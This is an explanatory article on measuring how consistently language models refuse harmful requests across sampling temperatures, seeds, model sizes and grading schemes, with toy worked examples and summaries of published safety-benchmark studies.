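# Comparing the safety stability of language models across sampling settings and model sizes

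## Sampling, refusal and model families

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers test this training with safety benchmarks, which are fixed lists of harmful requests and a rule for grading the replies. Because text generation is partly random, the same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Safety stability is the extent to which a model's decision on one prompt stays the same across runs and settings, not how often the model refuses on average.

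Most published comparisons report only an average, usually from one run. Larsen (2025) notes in *The Instability of Safety* that common benchmarks typically test each prompt once under one fixed setting. *SABER* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared 13 models on existing safety benchmarks and took one reply per prompt wherever a benchmark consisted of static prompts. Readers then rank the models by these scores.

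The safety ranking of models can change when the same test is repeated. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports two runs of one test on the same four model files, with one reply to each of 200 prompts and settings meant to remove all randomness. The models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe replies in one run, and their order was different in the other. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that, for the safer models it tested, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run score by an average of 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The study aims to detect differences between models of 5 to 20 points, so a single run is unreliable for detecting the smaller ones.

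Some averages are much steadier. *PASTABench* (2026), which tests whether models interrupt a misbehaving AI agent at the right time, ran seven models eight times over 1,139 cases. Most scores had a standard deviation below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22. Averaging over more cases makes scores steadier, but individual decisions can still change from run to run even when the average is steady.

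### From scores to words

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a decoder picks one token, the program appends that token to the text, and the computation starts again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the standard formula. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then the probability of token i is

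p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low T stretches the gaps between the scores, so that the top token takes nearly all the probability. A high T shrinks the gaps and spreads the probability out.

In a toy example, a user has just asked a model for something harmful, and the model's vocabulary has three tokens, with scores 3, 1 and 0. The first token begins a refusal, the second begins an answer that complies, and the third begins a question to the user.

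| Temperature | Refusal (score 3) | Willing answer (score 1) | Question (score 0) | What top-p 0.9 removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | willing answer and question |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% | question |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% | nothing |

At temperature 1 the willing answer comes up about one time in nine. At 0.5 it comes up about one time in 56.

The last column concerns top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They found that the low-probability tail of a model's distribution is unreliable, and that always maximising probability gives bland or repetitive text. Under top-p, the decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top that adds up to at least p, and rescales that list to total 100%. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the refusal token has only 84% of the probability,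 so the decoder also keeps the willing answer and the split becomes 88 to 12. At temperature 0.5 the refusal token alone exceeds 90%, so the decoder discards everything else, and the willing answer, already unlikely, becomes impossible at this step. A simpler rule, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k at 2, at every temperature it would remove only the question.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy decoding. In principle this gives the same reply every time, but tiny numerical differences on the server can still change which token is chosen. This is probably why the two supposedly identical runs above disagreed.

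A computer generates random numbers with an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. The decoder assigns each token a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, then picks the token whose stretch contains the next random number. If that number is 0.90 and the temperature is 1, the refusal token covers 0 to 0.84, so the decoder picks the willing answer. At temperature 0.5, the refusal token covers 0 to 0.98, so the same number from the same seed gives a refusal. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable under matched conditions, but the run is still a single random draw.

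The decoding configuration consists of temperature, top-p, top-k, seed and the limit on reply length. Changing it can move a benchmark score for reasons that have little to do with what the benchmark is meant to measure. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested one model on the same 500 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions under greedy decoding and under the benchmark's documented sampling settings. One configuration scored 17.2% and the other 57.2%. In one example, the greedy reply kept writing out the instructions and never gave a letter, so the scoring program found no answer to mark. Correctness changed on 274 questions, including 37 that the model got right only under the lower-scoring configuration.

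### How training produces refusals

Developers teach a language model to decline requests during post-training, which follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model only learns to predict text. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. They often then train it on comparisons between replies, or on rewards for good ones. Post-training changes the model's parameters so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal get higher scores. Other tokens remain possible but become less probable, by an amount that depends on the prompt.

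A small experiment by Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, shows how few safety examples can have an effect, and how narrow the effect can be. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, on a general instruction-following set, once with no safety examples and once with safety examples as 1% of the data. Then they sent harmful requests to both models, ten times each. Without safety examples, 38% of the plainly worded requests drew at least one harmful answer. With them, none did. But when the researchers reworded the requests, the second model still gave at least one harmful answer to 85% of them in the worst case. Its refusals depended on the phrasing of the training examples as well as on the harm. (The 38% is informative too. Even without any safety examples, most of the plain requests never drew a harmful answer, so not every harmless reply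 is evidence of safety training.)

### What a benchmark counts

AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of short instructions to produce something harmful. Evaluators may send these requests as written or disguise them first. Larsen sent them as written, using 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench after removing duplicates. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues (2024), also grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, because a model can answer a request without producing anything useful. SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues (2025), spreads its requests evenly over a detailed list of unsafe topics.

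The overall compliance rate depends heavily on the mix of topics, and on its own it can make a model's failures look worse than they are. Larsen used a keyword search to class 112 of the 876 prompts as requests for copyrighted material, and these drew full compliance 45.9% of the time. Those compliant replies make up 5.9% of all replies, the same as the overall compliance rate Larsen gives for Llama 3.1 8B. If the two figures describe the same runs, as seems likely, nearly all of that model's full compliance concerned copyright, and very little concerned hacking or weapons.

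Larsen's study produced 70,080 replies, too many to read by hand, so judges labelled each one as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with caveats) or compliance. A judge is a classifier or a second language model that follows written criteria. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. Despite its name, the ASR also covers plain requests that involve no attack.

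Studies can define attack success rate (ASR) differently. One may count partial answers as harmful while another does not, and the number of attempts per request also varies. Klerings and colleagues count a request as a success if any of ten replies is harmful. By that measure, the worst rewording raised the ASR of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by 60 points. With a single greedy reply per request, the rise was 24 points. The judge is another source of error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one model's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% when only the judge's prompt changed.

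### Families and sizes

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name and generation, usually in several sizes. Size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. An "8B" model has eight billion parameters.

Researchers apply both notions loosely in practice. Larsen counts Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, both from Alibaba, as one family, although they belong to different generations. Klerings and colleagues tested eight families in two sizes each, but their small Llama is version 3.1 and their large one is version 3.3, and their two Olmo models also come from different releases. The models in such pairs may differ in training as well as size. Tulu 3 is also hard to classify, since the Allen Institute for AI built it by applying its own post-training to Meta's Llama. It shares Llama's pretraining but not the refusal training of Meta's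 official Llama models.

Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts. These models contain many parallel sub-networks, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The total count covers every parameter the model stores, while the active count covers only those used to process one token. DeepSeek reports 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3. That makes it almost ten times the size of a 70B model without experts by total count, but about half the size by active count. Anyone claiming that larger models are safer, or less safe, therefore has to state which count they are using.

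### Recommended settings, and who can change them

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish recommended sampling settings, and the recommendations differ. The table lists the settings Klerings and colleagues used. They took these from the models' download pages when the pages listed any. The last column shows the result of applying each configuration to the toy example above.

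| Family | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Chance of the willing answer (scores 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 0% |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.90 | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | 5% |
| Gemma 3 | none given (1.0 assumed) | 0.95 | 64 | 12% |
| Fallback for other families | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 11% |

The scores are identical in every row, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the settings. Running each model with its developer's recommended settings shows evaluators how it is likely to behave for users, but not how much of a gap between two families is due to training. Running every model under one shared configuration better isolates the effect of training, but it tests some models with settings that few people use.

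Users of hosted models, which are available only through a provider's servers, are losing the choice of sampling settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* already recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0, on the ground that lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, both models ignore custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that later generations will reject requests containing custom values with an error.

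Anthropic has also restricted the three parameters in some newer models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that using them can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. A note from November implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as no longer supporting them and ignores any values users send.

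It is less clear which OpenAI models accept changes to sampling settings. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* states only that support for parameters differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message stating that gpt-5-nano accepts only a temperature of 1. A table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". The documentation for Kimi, the model line of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, says the temperature of one model, apparently Kimi K2.6, cannot be changed, while other models on the same page have adjustable defaults.

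Evaluators can still send a hosted model the same prompt many times, but to vary the temperature they increasingly need open-weight models, or older hosted ones that providers may soon retire. If the server returns an error, evaluators at least learn that they can't change the setting. It is worse for research when the server silently ignores the setting, as with Gemini 3.6 Flash. A temperature sweep on that model would produce several batches of replies at the same temperature, each labelled with a different one, and the results would appear to show that temperature makes no difference to safety.

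## Safety level and safety stability

A prompt's harmful-response probability is the share of harmful replies that a model approaches as it answers the same harmful request many times under one decoding configuration. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates this probability separately for each model, prompt and temperature, treating replies as independent tosses of a biased coin. If h of the n replies to prompt i are harmful, the estimate of its probability, p_i, is h/n. Replies may not be fully independent, and Broadwater warns that server conditions can affect several at once. Error bars based on the coin model would then be too narrow.

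The safety level L is the average of these probabilities over all N prompts:

L = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

The safety level L depends on the prompt list and the decoding configuration as much as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about attack success rates (ASRs). It treats a published ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability whose definition includes the configuration. An ASR estimates L only if it averages over single replies, which the any-of-ten count used by Klerings and colleagues does not do.

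### Two models at the same level

Suppose model A always answers the same 5% of prompts and refuses the rest, while model B answers each prompt 5% of the time. Both have a safety level of 5%, and either one gives about 50 harmful replies per run on 1,000 prompts.

If someone repeats the test, Model A answers the same 50 prompts. Model B also answers about 50, but probably only two or three of them are the same as before. Over 20 runs, no prompt changes its label for A, so A's flip rate is 0. For B, the chance that all 20 replies to a prompt are harmless is 0.95^20, or 36%, and the chance that all 20 are harmful is almost zero, so B's flip rate is about 64%.

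A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, shows what the level leaves out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses it to split the variation in benchmark scores into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to one question. With harmful replies coded as 1 and harmless ones as 0, it becomes

L(1 − L) = average of (p_i − L)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

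The left side depends only on the safety level and is 0.0475 for both models. All of it comes from differences between prompts (the first term) for A, and from differences between runs of the same prompt (the second term) for B. Safety stability concerns how the total divides between the two terms.

The division also determines how much extra runs improve the estimate. On 500 prompts drawn from a larger pool, a single run estimates either model's level with a standard error of about one percentage point. Twenty runs reduce this to 0.2 points for B but leave it unchanged for A, because the only uncertainty for A comes from which prompts were drawn.

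Neither model is obviously safer. They are equally safe for a user who sends one random request. A's developer can find all the failures on the list in one pass and train against them, whereas B can occasionally fail on any request, and a user whom B refuses may get a harmful answer by asking again. But anyone who sends a prompt that A fails on gets a harmful answer the first time.

Real models fall between these extremes, and sampling settings can change where they fall. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 plain malicious requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding configurations and sampled 49 replies per prompt in each. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance for individual prompts changed much more. As temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to get a harmful reply, while for others the chance rose from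 almost zero to a small value. The models became more like B, with little change in their safety level.

### Measures based on repeated runs

Larsen introduced the Safety Stability Index. Let n_refuse, n_partial and n_comply be the numbers of refusals, partial answers and compliant answers among the n replies to prompt i. Then:

SSI_i = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / n

Compliance rate_i = n_comply / n

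Flip rate = number of prompts with SSI_i below 1, divided by N

Share of unstable prompts = number of prompts with SSI_i below 0.8, divided by N

If only full compliance counts as harmful, the compliance rate estimates p_i, and its average over prompts estimates the safety level. The other three metrics measure stability. The table gives their expected values for four invented models over 20 runs, where each response is labelled either refusal or compliance. Model C always refuses 90% of the prompts and answers each of the others half the time. Model D answers everything. The last two rows show measures explained below.

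| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Mean SSI | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Flip rate, 20 runs | 0% | 64% | 10% | 0% |
| Unstable prompts (SSI below 0.8) | 0% | 0.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Flip rate, 2 runs | 0% | 9.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | undefined |

Model D is as unsafe as a model can be, yet it has a perfect SSI because the index depends only on how often the most common label occurs, whatever that label is. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a similar pattern in real models. They tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings in ten languages, with ten runs per prompt. To measure how much the ten labels varied, they used entropy, which is zero when all the labels agree. Entropy tended to be higher for safer models (a correlation of 0.59), while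 Grok, the family with the highest rates of unsafe replies, failed more consistently.

B and C are harder to rank because B is far less stable by flip rate, while C is far less stable by share of unstable prompts. One dissenting reply in 20 is enough for a flip, but a prompt needs at least five to fall below the 0.8 threshold, and B's prompts almost never have that many. B and C have nearly the same mean SSI. Larsen calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and small changes to it can reverse a ranking. Qwen 3 8B has slightly more unstable prompts than Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.75 (10.0% against 9.7%) but slightly fewer at 0.80 (11.8% against 12.0%). These gaps are too small to mean anything, so the two Qwen models are best regarded as tied.

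The number of runs matters even more. With two labels, a prompt flips at least once in n runs with probability

1 − p_i^n − (1 − p_i)^n

For model B, the chance of a flip is 9.5% in two runs, 23% in five, 64% in 20 and 99% in 100. With enough runs, every prompt flips unless its probability of a safe response is exactly 0 or 1. Readers therefore need to know the number of runs to interpret a flip rate.

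SSI also depends on the number of runs. A prompt that a model answers exactly half the time has an expected SSI of 0.69 over five runs and 0.59 over 20, approaching 0.50 as the number of runs increases. The 0.8 threshold adds a further distortion, because five runs can only give an SSI of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 25% of the time has an SSI below 0.8 in 35% of five-run tests and 59% of 20-run tests, so the same model looks more stable in the smaller test.

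Larsen's main figures pool 20 runs from four temperatures and five seeds. Pooling can show instability that a user at a fixed temperature would never see. Suppose a model answers five prompts out of 100 at temperature 0 and five different ones at temperature 1, with no variation between seeds. The flip rate is 0 at each temperature but 10% in the pooled runs. Larsen also computes flip rates within each temperature, and these are lower than the pooled rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, they range from 5.1% to 23.6%, compared with 27.3% for the pooled runs. However, each of the lower rates comes from only five runs, and using fewer runs would by itself reduce the flip rate. A fair comparison would be with five runs drawn at random from the pool.

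One way to avoid this drift is to count pairs of runs. If h of n replies to a prompt are harmful, the share of pairs with different labels is

2h(n − h) / (n(n − 1))

Averaged over prompts, this estimates the flip rate for two runs, 2p_i(1 − p_i), however many runs the evaluator made. More runs make the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, outcome consistency, to study whether AI agents succeed at the same task each time. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p_i − 1)² over tasks, where p_i is the success rate, and it equals one minus twice the two-run flip rate. Model B would score 0.81. But the paper replaces p_i with the success rate observed in a few runs, which makes its estimate slightly too high on average. With five runs, B's expected score is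 0.85.

### Ranges, agreement beyond chance, and rankings

The range of the safety level, its highest value minus its lowest across configurations, is the natural summary for benchmark users who care more about the effect of changing the settings than about individual prompts. The safety level in the worst configuration is more useful to a developer who releases an open-weight model and cannot control how people use it.

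Both figures compare averages, so changes on individual prompts can cancel out. A model that answers five prompts at one temperature and five different ones at another has a range of zero. Noise also inflates both figures, and the effect grows as an evaluator tests more configurations. Even if 20 configurations made no difference to model B, a single run of 500 prompts under each would still give a range of about 3.6 points and a worst configuration of about 6.8%.

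Fleiss' kappa measures how far runs agree beyond what chance would produce. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of pairs of runs that agree. P_e is the agreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random, which equals the sum of the squared label shares. Model B has 95% refusals and 5% harmful answers, so its P_e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Two runs of model B also agree on 90.5% of prompts, so its kappa is 0. Model A has a kappa of 1. Kappa helps show whether failures are tied to particular prompts. With two labels and a long prompt list, it is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts.

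Kappa works poorly when one label dominates. If a model answers each prompt one time in 1,000 and otherwise refuses, its runs agree 99.8% of the time, but its kappa is 0, the same as model B's. If a model always refuses, kappa is zero divided by zero. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which had five judges sort malicious coding requests, discusses the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a known paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) reports a dispute over whether kappa is at fault. The statistician Gwet rejects the way kappa calculates chance agreement, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that reliability is always hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. Well-trained models refuse most plain harmful requests, so safety evaluators will often encounter the paradox. In other data, correcting for chance agreement hardly matters. *Evaluating the Reliability and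 Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran language-model judges five times over the same replies and found so little difference between kappa and plain agreement that it dropped kappa.

Someone choosing between models may only want to know whether their safety ranking stays the same. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs of models in the same order, subtracting the number in reversed order, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs, so one reversal lowers tau from 1 to 0.87. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked six models under 12 different judge prompts and found a mean tau of 0.89, or slightly less than one reversed pair on average. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, and the reversals were among the models in between.

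Tau depends only on the order of the models, not on the size of the gaps between them. A reversal between two nearly identical models lowers tau as much as one between models 20 points apart, and if a higher temperature made every model ten points less safe, tau would still be 1. A rank correlation can also be high when the top-ranked item changes. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), which ranked prompts rather than models, found that the top prompt often changed between seeds even where the overall rankings were fairly similar.

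The order of the models can also depend on the statistic used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) counted the prompts that drew at least one harmful answer. By this count, an 8B Llama model was safer than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but the order changed after 1,000 replies per prompt. The four-model table suggests how this can happen. A model that always gave harmful answers to the same 10% of prompts would have a higher count than model B after two runs, but a lower one after three.

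### Rewording and attack

All the measures so far concern replies to exactly the same text. Rabanser and colleagues call stability across such replies consistency. They distinguish it from robustness, which concerns how a model behaves when conditions change, such as when someone paraphrases the instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model can be perfectly stable on each of two wordings of a request and still treat the two wordings differently.

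*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one whose wording was slightly more suggestive of bad intent. If it responded this way every time, both prompts would have an SSI of 1.

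A study of a different task suggests how large the gap between stability and robustness can be. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had language models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Repeated runs with the same model and task design had a median kappa of 0.91, but median agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. The models were classifying text, not deciding whether to refuse, so these figures don't carry over to safety training, but they show that good agreement between reruns is poor evidence of robustness.

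Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to paraphrase as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Like the range, this ratio can miss changes on individual tasks, because gains on some can offset losses on others. Evaluators of refusals would do better to compare p_i for each request with p_i for each of its rewordings.

Robustness to attack is a harder test than ordinary use because an attacker searches for the wording that works. An average over paraphrases describes what ordinary users will meet, since their wordings vary, but the relevant figure for an attack is closer to the maximum. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their framework. Larsen's prompts were plain requests, so a high SSI on them is no evidence that the same model would withstand disguised ones. A disguised request is a new prompt with its own harmful-response probability,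 and evaluators can measure its stability in the same way.

### Refusals and partial answers

With three labels, a change from refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip. Whether it is also a safety failure depends on what the partial answer contains. A vague overview may be harmless, but a refusal followed by working instructions is clearly a failure. Definitions of the partial label also vary widely. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), partial compliance is a vague or incomplete reply with no open refusal. The grading instructions in *ALTSTEER* (2026) define a partial refusal as any mixture of refusing and complying, including a reply that first refuses and then answers the question.

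Some developers now train models to give partial answers. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The training reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a safe overview can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal. If such a model gives an overview on one run and a refusal on the next, both replies may be within policy. Users may find the inconsistency annoying, but nobody has received dangerous help. A three-label index would still count the model as unstable.

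Averaged over the four models in Larsen's figures, the flip rate is 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and 11.4% if they count as refusals. Subtracting 11.4% from 24.9% gives 13.5%, the share of all prompts that alternated only between refusals and partial answers. These make up more than half of the prompts that flipped. By the same reasoning, 7.1% alternated only between partial answers and full compliance. The remaining prompts that flipped, about 4.3% of the total, drew both a refusal and full compliance. Flips between refusal and full compliance are therefore much rarer than the headline flip rate suggests, though the seriousness of the other flips depends on what the partial answers contained.

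It is better to judge whether replies are harmful before measuring stability. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives a workable rule in which the judge first checks whether the reply gives usable help towards the harmful goal. A reply that does cannot count as a refusal, even if it includes a warning or a phrase of refusal. Garbled and undecidable replies stay in the total but count as neither refusal nor harmful compliance. How replies are classified also affects the measured safety level. Broadwater compared Google's Gemma 3N E4B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions of failure. Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful replies counted, 11.37 times as often when other failures to refuse counted too, and 2.49 times as often when gibberish was added.

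### The minimum to report

A comparison of models needs at least two numbers for each model and configuration: the safety level and the two-run flip rate, both based on whether each reply was harmful. Evaluators can calculate both from the same replies if they run each prompt at least twice. Neither number changes systematically with the number of runs or depends on an arbitrary threshold. Merging them into one score would be a mistake, because high stability could then offset a poor safety level. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but severe failures.

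The level and the flip rate also have to be read together, because the level limits how high the flip rate can be. On average, two runs can disagree on at most 2L(1 − L) of the prompts, and they reach that maximum only if every prompt has the same probability of failure, as in model B. The maximum is 9.5% at a level of 5% and about 2% at a level of 1%. Suppose one model has a level of 5% and a two-run flip rate of 3%, and another has a level of 1% and a flip rate of 1.5%. The second model is safer and flips less often, but its flip rate is about three quarters of its maximum, compared with about a third for the first. Its failures are spread more randomly over the prompts, and a single run is more likely to miss them. Readers can also use the level and flip rate to calculate Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, which on a long prompt list is one minus the ratio of the flip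 rate to its maximum.

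## What changes when temperature and seed change

A calculation with only two possible replies shows roughly what temperature does to refusals. Suppose that after a harmful request a model can only refuse or comply, and let the margin m be the refusal score minus the compliance score. The formula that turns scores into probabilities then reduces to

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(m / T))

With a margin of 3, the model complies 4.7% of the time at temperature 1, 1.4% at 0.7 and about 0.005% at 0.3. With a margin of −3, it refuses 4.7% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at 0.3. Raising the temperature moves the refusal rate towards 50% for both kinds of prompt.

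The table applies this to an invented list of 100 prompts, 90 with a margin of 3 and ten with a margin of −3.

| Temperature | Compliance, margin 3 | Compliance, margin −3 | Safety level of the list | Two-run flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 11.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 81.8% | 24.6% | 29.8% |

As temperature rises, the flip rate increases much faster than the level. If the list held 50 prompts of each kind, the level would stay at exactly 50% and the flip rates would be the same as in the table. Raising the temperature can also lower the level. If the 90 refused prompts had a margin of 6, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 would lower the level from 10.0% to 9.7%, while the flip rate would still rise to 1.3%. The two-option model therefore predicts that a higher temperature makes a mostly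 refusing model less safe and a mostly complying model safer, unless the margins on one side are much larger than on the other.

Top-p sampling can eliminate the effect. With p at 0.9 and a margin of 3, the decoder discards compliance at every temperature up to about 1.37, and just above that compliance returns at about 10%. An evaluator who tested such a prompt only at 1.0 and 1.3 would see no flips and would have no warning of the 12% compliance rate at 1.5.

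Changing the seed does not change these probabilities, so no seed is safer than another in general. If a prompt gets a harmful response with some seeds but not others, its probability of a harmful response is strictly between 0 and 1, and estimating that probability requires many seeds.

### Longer replies and garbled ones

Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and the first token does not determine whether the model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 7B on JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. Under greedy decoding, 87 of the model's 91 refusals of harmful requests opened with the same few words. At temperature 2, 43% of the replies to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. Yet about 93% of the sampled replies on this benchmark were still refusals, so most of the replies that started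 differently also ended in refusal. The margin in the two-option model therefore makes more sense as a property of whole replies, comparing all those that refuse with all those that comply.

Howard and colleagues also measured how often models that refused a prompt under greedy decoding still refused it at temperature 2, using seven models and 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmless. Between 84% and 98% of refusals remained, depending on the model and the benchmark, with a mean of 91.9%. If every prompt had a margin of about 4.9, the mean would be the same, and the models would comply only 0.8% of the time at temperature 1. This conversion is rough because prompts differ in their margins, every model ran with some rule for discarding unlikely tokens, and garbled replies counted as lost refusals. Some of the lost refusals were also for harmless requests that the model should have answered.

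Howard and colleagues avoided most of the loss without retraining. Their program first decodes greedily, keeps the reply if it opens like a refusal, and otherwise starts again with ordinary sampling. This raised the mean from 91.9% to 98.3%. Prompts that the model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding were a smaller concern, since only 0.72% to 1.40% of their samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

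At very high temperatures, a model can also look safer because its replies no longer make sense. As temperature rises, the decoder picks more tokens from the unreliable tail of the distribution, and a judge may label the resulting nonsense harmless because it can't help anyone commit a crime. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* addresses a related problem by recommending that evaluators report how many replies contain a final answer alongside the rate of unsafe answers, because a missing answer is not a successful refusal.

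### Four models, four temperatures, five seeds

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, varied temperature and seed together. Each of its four models, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered the 876 plain requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature. Larsen turned off top-p and top-k, used no system prompt, and limited replies to 512 tokens. With top-p off, the decoder never discards an unlikely compliant opening, so users who keep the developers' recommended settings may see fewer flips than Larsen did.

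The table gives the flip rates with three labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, was the judge throughout.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs | Replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
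| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% | 82.9% |

The largest average change comes between temperatures 0 and 0.3. A prompt with a margin of 3 would almost never flip at 0.3, so the prompts behind this change must already have been close to even odds. For example, a prompt with a margin of 1 has a 3.4% chance of compliance at 0.3 and a 27% chance at temperature 1. With five seeds, a flip would appear about 16% of the time at 0.3 and 79% at 1.

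Temperature affects the models differently. Llama is almost as stable as Gemma at temperature 0 but is the least stable of the four at temperature 1. Qwen 3's stability barely changes above 0.3. An evaluator who tested at only one temperature could rank Llama second or last, depending on the temperature. Over all 20 runs, only Gemma's stability clearly differs from the rest, since the 95% confidence intervals of the other three models overlap.

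Gemma also refused least often. It gave partial answers 14.4% of the time, and its low flip rate means it gave many of them consistently. By contrast, Qwen 3 fully complied in only about 1% of its replies, but more than a quarter of its prompts changed label at least once.

Temperature had a statistically clear but small overall effect. The mean Safety Stability Index (SSI), the average share of runs that carry a prompt's most common label, fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Kendall's W was 0.038, on a scale from 0 (prompts share no order when ranking the four temperatures by stability) to 1 (every prompt ranks them in the same order). This fits the two-option model if most prompts have margins too large for any temperature up to 1 to matter.

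The choice of labels matters about as much as the temperature. Counting partial answers as either compliance or refusals lowers the flip rate and reduces the share of prompts with an SSI below 0.8 from 10.2% to about 5%.

### Less compliance at temperature 1

Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, where it made up 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that the higher temperature may have produced less coherent text that failed to engage with the request, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean the models were safer.

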